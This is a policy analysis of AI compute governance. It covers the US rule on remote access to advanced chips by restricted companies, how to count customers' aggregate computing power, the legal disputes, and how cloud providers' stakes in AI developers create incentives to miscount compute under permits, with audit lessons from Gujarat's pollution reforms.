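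No customer comes near 12 million alone, but the first three together reach 12.7 million, so the operator needs a licence if it has to add them up. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find the rule unclear on whether access for separate restricted customers counts together, and they advise operators to write down the method they choose. The bureau's preamble refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", while several law firms paraphrase the rule with "companies". The singular favours counting each customer separately. But that reading would let a data centre serve ten unrelated Chinese companies with 700 chips each, which would defeat much of the rule's purpose, so a cautious operator would count them together.

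The second difficulty is capacity that customers share. Cloud customers often reserve some machines and use more when they need them. Suppose a restricted company reserves 500 H100s in a cluster of 2,000 and may use another 500 for up to two hours a day. The operator could count its access in at least four ways:

| Method | H100s counted | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved chips only | 500 | 7.9 million |
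| Average over the day | 542 | 8.6 million |
| Most the customer may use at once | 1,000 | 15.8 million |
| Whole cluster from which it draws | 2,000 | 31.6 million |

The third method best fits the rule's key word, "access", because the customer can reach 1,000 chips whether or not it uses them. An average would turn a limit on capacity into something closer to a limit on use. The fourth method would overstate access unless the customer could take over the whole cluster.

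Services that answer requests with a ready-made model are harder still, because the customer never has any particular chip. If the operator divided the cluster's chips among customers by their share of tokens, a restricted company with 2 per cent of the tokens would count as having 2 per cent of the chips, even though all of them are available to handle its requests.

The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. A cloud that rents a restricted company 300 H100s in each of three countries supplies 4.7 million units at each site but 14.2 million in all. Whether it needs a licence depends on whether its network links the sites in this way, and large clouds design their networks so that customers can move work between sites. Sites that belong to unrelated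 companies would not normally be linked, so a restricted company could rent 700 chips from each of several clouds without any of them crossing the threshold.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recommends that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted companies from the rest. This would solve most of the counting problems. If the Malaysian operator moved all its restricted customers into a pool of 700 chips and gave them no access to any others, their access could never exceed 11.1 million units, however the bureau added up that access. The drawback is that the operator could not lend the pool idle chips from elsewhere.

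### Customers' customers and missing answers

The start-up in the first table counts even though it is not a restricted company, because the rule covers computing supplied "to or for" one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the preamble extends this to a customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them or provides models to it.

The training cases are definite projects, with a contract that the operator can ask to see. Providing models is much less clearly defined. For example, a European software firm might rent 5,000 H100s to run a chatbot for thousands of businesses, a few of them Chinese. Counting all 5,000 chips would give 79 million units and require a licence because of a handful of subscribers. Counting only the share that serves the Chinese businesses would require the software firm's request records, which the data centre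 operator doesn't have. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect that operators may have to amend their contracts to get this information, and that their customers may have to amend theirs in turn.

A supplier cannot protect itself by not asking questions. Jones Day note that American export law defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. The supplier must also obtain enough information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

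This presumption is somewhat like the substitute values in American emissions rules, which charge a power station more when its monitor fails. A data centre that keeps poor customer records risks losing its supply of chips, even if all its customers are harmless. But operators are penalised for missing information about customers' identities, not for bad measurement. An operator could correctly name every restricted customer and still understate how many chips each can access, and the supplier would be unlikely to notice.

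The supplier's duty also applies mainly at the time of sale. It has to warn the recipient that later renting more than 12 million units to restricted companies will need a licence. The recipient then has to track its own total. If the Malaysian operator's total were 11 million units and a restricted customer asked for 100 more H100s, the operator would have to refuse the order, free other chips first or obtain a licence before switching them on.

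### The exception for recommendation systems

The retailer's 300 chips may not count, because the rule exempts computing for a "commercial recommender system". The definition, as quoted by WilmerHale, covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and excludes any system that generates new content. The bureau reasons that recommendations do not pose the same threat to national security. It still requires a report whenever a company relies on the exception.

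In this case, applying the rule requires knowing what the chips are doing. If the retailer trained a recommender by day and used the same chips at night to write product descriptions, it would no longer meet the "exclusively" condition, and its 4.7 million units would count. A power meter could not reliably detect this, because training a recommender involves the same repeated cycle of calculation and adjustment as training other neural networks, and the lawful and unlawful uses may differ only in what the finished model produces. The operator would have to rely on the retailer's declaration or inspect its software.

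Lawyers also describe the exception's scope differently. Holland & Knight apply it to computing that a customer uses exclusively for recommendations, so the Malaysian operator could leave out the retailer and count only its other customers. WilmerHale apply it when the data centre provides computing power only for a recommender. Read strictly, that version would deny the retailer the exemption because the operator has other restricted customers. The total would then be 17.4 million units if the bureau added up all four customers.

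### The deadline of 17 February 2027

A data centre that was already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so, or it will "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that the operator must have the licence by then, so a pending application is not enough.

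The provision does not define "significant volume". Jones Day reads it as the 12 million threshold, and WilmerHale says the bureau appears to have that figure in mind. This is the most natural reading, because the preamble uses the same phrase to describe the main licence requirement, to which the threshold applies. Still, an operator that rents 300 H100s to one Chinese company cannot be certain that it may continue without a licence. The comment period closes only 29 days before the deadline, which leaves the bureau little time to clarify the point in response.

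WilmerHale also argues that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. The main requirement applies to shipments and transfers, and an operator that continues an existing rental may be making neither. The stated consequence is consistent with this gap, since the operator faces the loss of future chips but no explicit order to stop the service.

### Earlier American rules for clouds

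The bureau based its rule on capacity after several other approaches. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained powerful models. In September 2024 it proposed regular reports from American companies that trained such models or owned very large computing clusters. Neither proposal had become a final rule when President Trump revoked the AI executive order behind them in January 2025.

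The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration published that same month, would have controlled where AI chips were located. It required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and small quantities. Large approved operators could place no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside a list of allied countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one country off the list, according to the text of the regulations on CustomsMobile. Operators headquartered in the United States had to keep at least half of their AI computing power there. The framework already used aggregate TPP as its unit, but operators had to add up the chips they owned, which they could do from their own asset registers, rather than the chips each customer could reach.

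Chip makers and foreign governments objected to the framework. Nvidia and AMD argued that its limits could push countries towards Chinese technology, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce the framework, which the new rule formally repeals. But it also issued a policy statement, described in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, warning that supplying chips to a cloud that trains models for Chinese companies was a sign of possible use for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning set no quantity for clouds to measure.

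In January 2026 the US government partly opened direct sales to China when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced, in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), that it would consider applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. The conditions, set out in the Federal Register (2026), included a cap on shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to American customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory had to examine the chips before export. The recipient had to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, but these two requirements check only who uses the chips, not how much computing they do.

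Meanwhile, Congress considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would have expanded the bureau's powers over access to American technology through cloud services. WilmerHale reports that the bill won some bipartisan support but has not become law. The bureau had urged Congress to pass the bill, which is now relevant to whether the bureau could act without it.

### The dispute over legal authority

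Export-control law traditionally covers the movement of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents a chip in Malaysia receives none of these, only the results of its calculations. The bureau itself had said in earlier guidance, which WilmerHale quotes, that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. WilmerHale argues that the new rule makes a significant exception to this guidance, and that it is unclear whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the bureau to impose every part of the rule. The bureau's support for a new statute strengthens this argument, because it suggests that officials thought they needed one.

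The government answers that the rule regulates hardware. The bureau calls it "a logical extension of existing controls", since exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a restricted company and the new rule covers chips sent elsewhere for that company's use. On this view, the rental is the forbidden end use of an exported product, and export law has long restricted end uses. The argument is strongest for new shipments, where a supplier knows in advance that the chips will serve a restricted company. It is weaker for chips that have been in a foreign data centre for years, where only the customer changes.

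The bureau also claims that some rentals were already illegal. Since October 2023, its rules have required a licence for advanced chips sent "for an entity" with headquarters in a restricted country. Holland & Knight quote the bureau's position in the preamble that this phrase always covered a restricted company that was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than 50 per cent of the total compute. The bureau says that companies that broke this requirement should report themselves.

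The 50 per cent test is a second measurement, and its results can be quite different. If a data centre with 400 H100s rents 220 of them to a Chinese company, the customer has 55 per cent of the capacity, which may be a problem under the old rule, but only 3.5 million units, less than a third of the new threshold. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s rents out 1,000, the customer has only 10 per cent of the capacity but 15.8 million units, which may be a problem under the new rule.

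The share also depends on whether "total compute" means the chips available or the work done. If a customer rents 40 per cent of the chips and keeps them constantly busy, while the other chips are busy half the time, that customer accounts for 57 per cent of the chip-hours used. An operator that had no reason to track chip usage in 2024 might now be unable to calculate the second figure.

Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban had existed since 2023 without companies noticing. The 2023 text did not expressly mention computing delivered as a service, and the bureau's own guidance on cloud services suggested that it was not covered. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praised the rule for closing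 loopholes that China had exploited for years, which suggests that the conduct had not already been forbidden.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's term for AI, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as evidence that the agencies themselves also disagreed over whether to issue it.

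The legal argument affects what a government can ask cloud providers to measure. A regulator can tie a capacity limit to the exported chip by describing it as a condition on where the machine goes and whom it serves. A permit for a stated number of operations would regulate the service itself, month after month, and would be harder to defend as an export control. The United States would probably need a new statute to create such a permit, even for the foreign customers this rule already covers.

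## Incentives to miscount when the cloud also has a stake in AI models

The US remote access rule makes data-centre operators measure the companies that pay them. A permit system would make the largest cloud providers do the same, but their interests are more complicated because Microsoft, Amazon and Google all rent computing to AI developers, own shares in some of them and train models that compete with others. Such a company could gain by undercounting or overcounting, depending on whose work it is measuring.

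### What the clouds sell and own

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have the largest cloud businesses by revenue, in that order, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). The table shows their sales for July to September 2026 alongside their other interests in AI.

| Company | Cloud sales | Own models | Shares in developers | Developers it supplies |
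|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | $46.0 billion | Nova | Anthropic | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta |
| Microsoft (Azure) | $33.2 billion | MAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Google (Google Cloud) | $30.7 billion | Gemini | Anthropic, SpaceX | Anthropic |

Google's figure includes subscriptions to its office software, so the three are not strictly comparable.

Microsoft has the closest tie to a single developer. It received $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in one quarter, almost 11 per cent of its total sales, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). The sum combines payments for cloud services with a share of OpenAI's revenue, and Microsoft did not say how much came from each. The revenue share is reportedly 20 per cent and runs until 2030, subject to a cap. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion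 of Azure services. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI at that time and 24 per cent by September 2026.

At the end of 2025, Microsoft had $625 billion of signed commercial contracts still to fulfil. OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of that amount, according to StatementDog's transcript of the earnings call, *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* shows that the total had reached $677 billion by September 2026. Microsoft has also begun selling its own MAI models to business customers, in competition with OpenAI's.

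Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI. In the third quarter of 2025, it made a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investments, not far below the $11.4 billion operating profit of its entire cloud business that quarter (Amazon, 2026). It has since signed a new cloud agreement with OpenAI, and it sells both developers' models to other companies through its Bedrock service. AWS had $578 billion of contracts still to fulfil in October 2026, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026).

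Google rents computing to Anthropic, owns shares in it and competes with it through Gemini. Google also sells its TPU chips and has an investment in SpaceX that contributed to an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). SpaceX develops the Grok models, and Epoch AI found that it rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. If SpaceX's data centres metered compute for permits, SpaceX would measure two of its competitors, one of which is also its shareholder.

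Oracle's position is simpler. It was one of OpenAI's main suppliers at the end of 2025, so it has a large customer to keep, but it has no leading model of its own to protect.

### Reasons to count too little or too much

A cloud could undercount to keep a large customer. OpenAI no longer has to buy all its computing from Microsoft, so it could move future work to a cloud that reports lower counts. Something similar seems to happen in credit rating. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

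A shareholding adds to this incentive to undercount. If extra training raised OpenAI's value by $1 billion, Microsoft's 24 per cent stake would be worth $240 million more, and Microsoft might also receive more from its share of OpenAI's revenue. This motive weakens as Microsoft's stake shrinks, but Microsoft has more reason to undercount to keep OpenAI's business as OpenAI gains more choice of suppliers.

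The incentive is strongest when a cloud measures its own training, because it keeps the whole benefit of a better model. No customer receives a bill, and no other company has a log to compare with the cloud's. The cloud could leave out some hours or record them as work for another part of the business, such as search or advertising. Google DeepMind used the equivalent of about 1.58 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Leaving out 5 per cent of that would hide the equivalent of 79,000 H100s, which could perform the imagined permit's 5 × 10^25 operations in about 19 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

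When the customer is a rival, the cloud gains from overcounting its compute. An inflated reading would use up the rival's permit early or, in a tradable scheme, force it to buy allowances it did not need. Delay could do as much damage as a false reading. The cloud might take a week to confirm a permit balance, or pause a run on the pretext of investigating a discrepancy. A regulator would struggle to prove that a delay was deliberate, because ordinary delays are common. For example, late deliveries from outside suppliers held down Microsoft's spending on capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* (2026).

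These incentives often conflict within one company. Google would benefit as a competitor if Anthropic's training stopped early, but it would lose as a shareholder and a supplier. 鲍 reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable frontier models to exist within two or three years and most businesses to use several of them. A company that plans to sell all of those models has less reason to hold one back. A regulator therefore cannot reliably predict from shareholdings whether a cloud provider will overcount or undercount.

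### Why honest bills are not enough

In ordinary billing, the customer objects if the cloud provider overstates the hours used, and the provider loses money if it understates them, so a figure that both accept is probably close to the truth.

A permit reading lacks that tension. The developer wants a low figure, and a cloud that wants to keep the developer as a customer has little reason to object to one. The developer's logs protect well against an overcount, because the developer will produce them in any dispute. But if the logs show more operations than the cloud reported, the developer has no reason to mention it.

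Accurate billing ensures only that accelerator-hours are counted correctly. A cloud could still report far too few operations by misstating utilisation or number format.

For the same reason, concern for reputation discourages overcounting more than undercounting. Customers would avoid a cloud that overcounted their compute, but an undercount does them no direct harm, and some might welcome it. If an undercount were exposed, the cloud would lose business mainly from governments, which buy cloud services themselves, and from companies that began to doubt its other records.

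### What an overrun is worth

A cloud that cares only about money would let a run exceed its permit if:

gain > probability of detection × (penalty + other losses)

Suppose the developer's cluster of 16,384 H100s continues training for nine days after the permit runs out on day 89. At an assumed rent of $3 per accelerator-hour, the cloud would take in:

16,384 × 24 × 9 × $3 ≈ $10.6 million

If the regulator detected one in five such overruns, a penalty of more than $53 million would by itself make them unprofitable. But rent may be the smallest part of the gain. The table compares it with three other possible gains. The $1 billion increase in the model's value and the loss of 1 per cent of a customer's business are illustrations, not estimates. For the customer's spending, the table uses OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which would come to $40 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate.

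| Source of the gain | Gain | Penalty needed if 20% are detected | Penalty needed if 5% are detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for nine days | $10.6 million | $53 million | $212 million |
| 24 per cent of a $1 billion rise in a developer's value | $240 million | $1.2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Keeping 1 per cent of a customer's $40 billion for one year | $400 million | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| All of a $1 billion rise in the value of the cloud's own model | $1 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion |

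Even the figure for lost rent is probably too high. Jassy told investors that customers take new AI capacity almost as soon as Amazon installs it, so a cloud that stopped the run could soon rent the machines to someone else. If the developer had reserved the cluster for a fixed period, it would owe the rent even if training stopped. A large cloud would therefore risk little rent by enforcing the permit, and would have more reason to miscount to protect a future contract, a shareholding or its own model.

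A fixed fine of a few million dollars would be too small to offset those larger gains, but a fine based on worldwide sales could offset them. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. Three per cent of Microsoft's annual sales, at the latest quarterly rate, would be about $11 billion. A fine of that size would outweigh every gain in the table if the regulator caught one overrun in five, but if it caught only one in twenty, the fine would not outweigh the gain from the cloud's own model.

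Reputational losses can close part of the gap. AWS sells computing at a rate of $184 billion a year, so losing 1 per cent of its customers' business for a year would cost it $1.84 billion in revenue. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss is $368 million. That is about 35 times the rent from the overrun, but only a little more than a third of the assumed $1 billion gain in the value of an Amazon model.

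Improving detection is more practical than imposing ever larger fines. Raising the chance of detection from 5 to 20 per cent cuts the fine needed to deter miscounting by three-quarters, and also reduces the risk that one mistaken reading leads to a ruinous fine.

### Auditing a cloud from its own records

The compute provisioning audit that Avellar and Grunewald propose is the most concrete plan for checking clouds in the near term, so it is a useful test. It has four steps, and the cloud provider performs all of them:

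1. It collects records of which machines it assigned to each customer, along with bills and any available readings of utilisation or power.
2. It calculates each customer's operations with the standard formula.
3. It adds up the customer's jobs and compares their accelerator-hours with the hours it billed.
4. It sends the totals and supporting records to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor.

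Suppose the developer trains for 98 days at 40 per cent utilisation and performs 5.5 × 10^25 operations, about 10 per cent more than its permit allows. To hide the overrun, the cloud could report a utilisation of 36.4 per cent, which would bring the reported total down to 5.0 × 10^25, exactly the permitted amount. The comparison in step 3 would not detect this, because the hours in the job records would still match the hours on the invoice.

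A cloud that wanted a low total could avoid collecting counter readings instead of falsifying them, because the proposal lets it use a default value if it cannot measure utilisation directly. With a default of 30 per cent, the same run would appear as 4.1 × 10^25 operations, and almost a fifth of the permit would appear unused. Substitute values like those in the American emissions rules would remove the incentive to avoid collecting readings, if the regulator set them above the utilisation that large training runs normally reach.

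For its own training, which it does not invoice, the cloud could also decide which jobs belonged to its AI laboratory.

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods depend to some extent on trusting the exporter or chip owner, which could falsify its documents. They argue that imperfect checks are still useful because each one makes cheating harder and their effects add up. This is a reasonable standard for export controls. But they designed the audit for foreign clouds that sell computing to restricted customers, not for a company measuring its own laboratory's use. Permit accounting is also more demanding because it requires a specific number to subtract from a balance.

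Auditors could make a cloud provider's records harder to falsify by choosing which machines and days to check and demanding the original counter readings at short notice. The provider would then need false readings that matched its power, network and repair records. But an auditor who sees only the provider's files can check only whether they are consistent, and consistent files are easier to fake than the work itself.

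### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured their pollution and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board. The safeguards looked strict, since auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit a plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

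By 2009, the board, the auditors and the plants all considered the reports unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 in the new system for two years and left 240 in the old one. The new system changed four things:

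- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about 10 days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

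Under the old system, 29 per cent of the audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. For particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney smoke, for example, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit when the true figure was 59 per cent, according to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues. They reported nearly three-quarters of plants as just below the limit, when only 19 per cent were.

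Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants responded by cutting pollution 28 per cent, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

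The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Other evidence from the study suggests paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

Cloud metering still closely resembles Gujarat's old system, because a developer renting compute chooses and pays the company that measures its use, just as Gujarat's plants chose and paid their auditors. Those auditors already risked losing their certification, but this severe penalty achieved little because nobody checked their readings.

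An important part of the experiment, the repeat measurement by a second team, is harder to copy for AI training. A factory pollutes day after day, so the second team could return 10 days later and measure the same chimney. After a training run ends, its chips move to other work. Rerunning parts of the training from saved copies of the model could check some of the work, but only with the developer's data and cooperation. To count operations independently, the second team would need to take its own readings during the run.

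Suppose a regulator's team duplicated the readings for one week in five, chosen at random and without telling the cloud's metering staff. In a 14-week run, the chance that the team would check at least one week is:

1 − 0.8^14 ≈ 96 per cent

If the cloud spread the hidden overrun evenly over all 14 weeks, it would almost certainly face a check, but each week's reading would be only 9 per cent too low, about as much as two meters might differ without any cheating. If it concentrated the overrun in two weeks, the chance of a check would fall to 36 per cent. But it would then have to report less than 40 per cent of the work done in those weeks, and that sudden drop would attract attention even without a second reading.

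A small, steady bias is therefore harder to prove, and the regulator would have to combine checks from many rentals to do so. If a cloud's readings averaged 9 per cent below the duplicates for developers in which it owned shares, but matched the duplicates for everyone else, measurement error would be a poor explanation for the difference.

### Auditors and second readings

The easiest part of Gujarat's system to copy is how it chose and paid auditors. A compute regulator could charge every permit holder a fee, pay auditors from the pooled fees, and assign them to clouds at random for a few years at a time. The regulator should also bar auditors from selling other services to the clouds they audit. Duflo and colleagues note that American law already restricts such services for auditors of listed companies.

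A fund of this kind would help a regulator with few inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald say the Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and outdated technology, and that the accredited auditors in their proposals do not yet exist. But independent auditors working only from the cloud provider's files would be in a weaker position than those in Gujarat, who took their own samples.

A second reading from the customer would mainly protect against overcounting. If Google's meter showed that Anthropic had used 5 × 10^25 operations and Anthropic's training logs showed 4.5 × 10^25, the regulator would have a dispute to settle. But when both companies want a low total, matching readings are little evidence that the count is accurate.

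Chip makers could provide more independent readings. Nvidia's monitoring service already collects utilisation data from operators that enrol, although the program runs on the operator's machines. A regulator could have the readings sent directly to an auditor as well. But Nvidia also sells chips to the clouds and invests in developers. According to the stock-market site invest24, it committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic in a deal in which Microsoft committed up to $5 billion. Nvidia would probably like its customers to use more computing, and a meter that undercounted would let them use more under the same permit.

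Google makes its own TPUs and Amazon makes its own Trainium chips, so the chip maker's reading is not an independent check on the cloud's when the chips are in the maker's own data centres. Google already sells TPUs to others, and Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud by the end of 2027. For chips in a competitor's data centre, a maker such as Google could supply a more independent second reading, although it would be measuring a rival's compute.

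### A separate company for the meter

Electricity regulators have dealt with a similar conflict of interest. In most European countries, the local network company reads the meters. That company may belong to a group that also sells electricity to homes and businesses, competing with suppliers that depend on its meter readings. It could favour the group's supply business by biasing or delaying the readings.

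The European Union's Electricity Directive of 2019 lets such groups keep their networks, but requires the network business to be a separate legal entity that makes its own decisions about running the network. Its managers may not help run the group's generation or supply businesses day to day. A compliance officer checks that the network company treats all suppliers alike, and reports to the regulator every year. Governments can exempt companies with fewer than 100,000 connected customers, because separation is expensive for small firms.

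In computing, this model would put the meters in a separate subsidiary of the cloud provider. Its managers would have no role in selling cloud services or developing AI models, and their bonuses would not depend on the success of either. The subsidiary would install the metering software, hold the signing keys and send readings to the regulator. Small cloud providers without AI models or shares in AI developers could use an assigned auditor instead.

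A metering subsidiary would make it harder for a sales manager or laboratory director to influence a reading. But the parent company would still own it, and a cloud's stake in a model might be worth far more than a power company's gain from a favourable meter. A stronger safeguard would be to give the meters to a body with no owners in the industry, funded by permit fees. That body would need equipment inside the data centres and staff who understood each cloud's systems, so it would probably take longer to set up than an audit.

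Whoever ran the meters would also need the register of installed chips, to know that the readings covered every machine.

### The same rules for a cloud's own models

A regulator could apply the broad definition of a compute provider that Heim and colleagues favour by making each cloud treat its own laboratory as a customer. Google DeepMind would need a permit number before Google assigned it a cluster, just as Anthropic would. Google would record DeepMind's work with the same counters and produce an internal invoice for the accelerator-hours. An auditor could then compare that invoice with the job records, as in the proposed provisioning audit.

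An internal invoice would still be weaker evidence than a commercial one. No money leaves the company, so neither side loses much if the figure is wrong. Google could also assign the missing hours to another department without changing its total costs. An auditor would therefore have to examine all large uses of AI chips in the group, including those supposedly unrelated to model development.

Unequal rules would also distort competition. If clouds metered outside customers strictly but reported their own use without metering it, a permit would restrict Anthropic more than Google. Developers would have another reason to buy their own machines or merge with a cloud provider. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the American and British competition authorities were already examining ties between clouds and AI developers. They expected closer oversight of clouds to have little effect on competition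 because it would cover only a few very large providers and customers. That may be true if clouds only keep records, but under a permit system a cloud's meter readings could determine when a competitor had to stop training.

If a regulator could afford independent meters at only a few sites, it should start with the sites where clouds train their own models. Outside customers can at least contest an overcount, and their invoices establish the number of hours. At a cloud's own laboratory, the independent meter might be the only evidence that did not come from the permit holder.

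## Rivals' confidential data and the cost of metering

Google rents computing power to Anthropic and trains models that compete with Anthropic's, so a permit system that relied on Google's meters would give Google a detailed record of a rival's work. More accurate meters would make this problem worse, because the record would be more useful to a competitor. Someone would also have to pay for the meters, and the cost would be hardest on small cloud providers.

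### What a usage record reveals

Even a single total gives a lot away. The rule of six operations per parameter for each token also works in reverse. A rival that knows the total and can guess the ratio of tokens to parameters can use it to estimate the model's size:

parameters = √(operations ÷ (6 × tokens per parameter))

A rival who knows that a run used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP and guesses 35 tokens per parameter would estimate that the model has 400 billion parameters. Guesses of 20 and 100 tokens per parameter give about 530 billion and 240 billion. If the true ratio is 35, a rival with a rough idea of the developer's methods would therefore know the size to within a factor of two. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula gives the number of active parameters instead of the total.

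The dates of a training run may be more useful to a rival than its size. When the run's steady load stops, the developer has probably finished the main stage of training, and a later rise in outside traffic may mean that a release is close. A competitor could respond by launching its own product earlier or cutting its prices.

Cloud providers already have much of this information in the billing and maintenance records that Heim and colleagues describe. The table compares these records with the additions a permit would require.

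| Information | What a competitor could learn | What the cloud has today | What a permit system would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Size and dates of a run, choice of hardware, growth in demand | Billing records | A copy for the regulator |
| Power and network traffic | When training stops and a service starts | Maintenance records | A duty to keep and analyse them |
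| Tensor activity and clock speed | How efficiently the developer's software runs | Readings at some clouds | Readings from every covered machine |
| Number format, recomputed results | Training methods | Usually nothing | The developer's declaration |
| Purpose of the job | Plans for a new model | Whatever the customer has told its sales staff | A declaration before the job starts |
| Permit balance | Computing done at other clouds | Nothing | A figure in the regulator's ledger |

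The most surprising leak comes from the permit's remaining balance, which can show a provider how much compute a customer has used at its rivals. Suppose a developer with a permit for 5 × 10^25 FLOP has used 2 × 10^25 at Google, and Google looks up the permit and sees 1.5 × 10^25 remaining. Google then knows that the developer used the other 1.5 × 10^25 elsewhere, which its own billing records could not have shown.

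The ledger could instead return only a yes or a no when a cloud provider asks to reserve an amount. But a provider with unlimited requests could halve the possible range of the developer's remaining balance each time, and after seven requests it would know the balance to within 1 per cent of the permit. Requiring the developer to sign every request would prevent this.

### The competition authorities' findings

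The best evidence on what cloud providers learn about AI developers comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply contracts and internal documents about their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers the information they provided up to September 2024.

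At least one cloud could see its partner's customer numbers, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance information. One cloud described its partnership as a "crystal ball" that showed what infrastructure AI would need for years ahead. Clouds that offer other companies' models as ready-made services can also see which models customers choose, including models from developers that have no partnership with the cloud. At least one cloud compared the use of its own models with the use of other companies' models and drew on the comparison in business decisions.

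The FTC staff did not study metering or assess whether anyone had broken the law. Cloud providers received some of the information because developers had agreed to share it as part of an investment. A permit system would add to what those developers already share, but a developer that had shared little with its cloud provider would lose more confidentiality.

The commissioners disagreed about the report. When the FTC published it, Lina Khan, then the chair, said such partnerships could lock developers in, keep key inputs from start-ups and reveal sensitive information. Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part and emphasised AI's promise for growth and productivity (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

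A developer that doesn't trust its cloud provider with this information may find it hard to leave. Anthropic agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, according to press reports cited by the FTC staff. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. Software written for one maker's chips may also need rewriting for another's.

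The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the whole cloud market in its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025). It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in 2024, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider each year. It attributed the low rate of switching to technical differences between clouds and the fees that providers charge for moving data out. But it concluded that agreements to spend a set amount with one cloud did not harm competition in their current form, so it was less concerned about them than the FTC staff were.

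The 1 per cent figure mostly describes ordinary businesses. The CMA noted that a small number of customers, mainly model developers, rented most AI computing, and that large customers were more likely to use several clouds. Frontier developers can probably move new training runs more easily than a typical company can move its databases.

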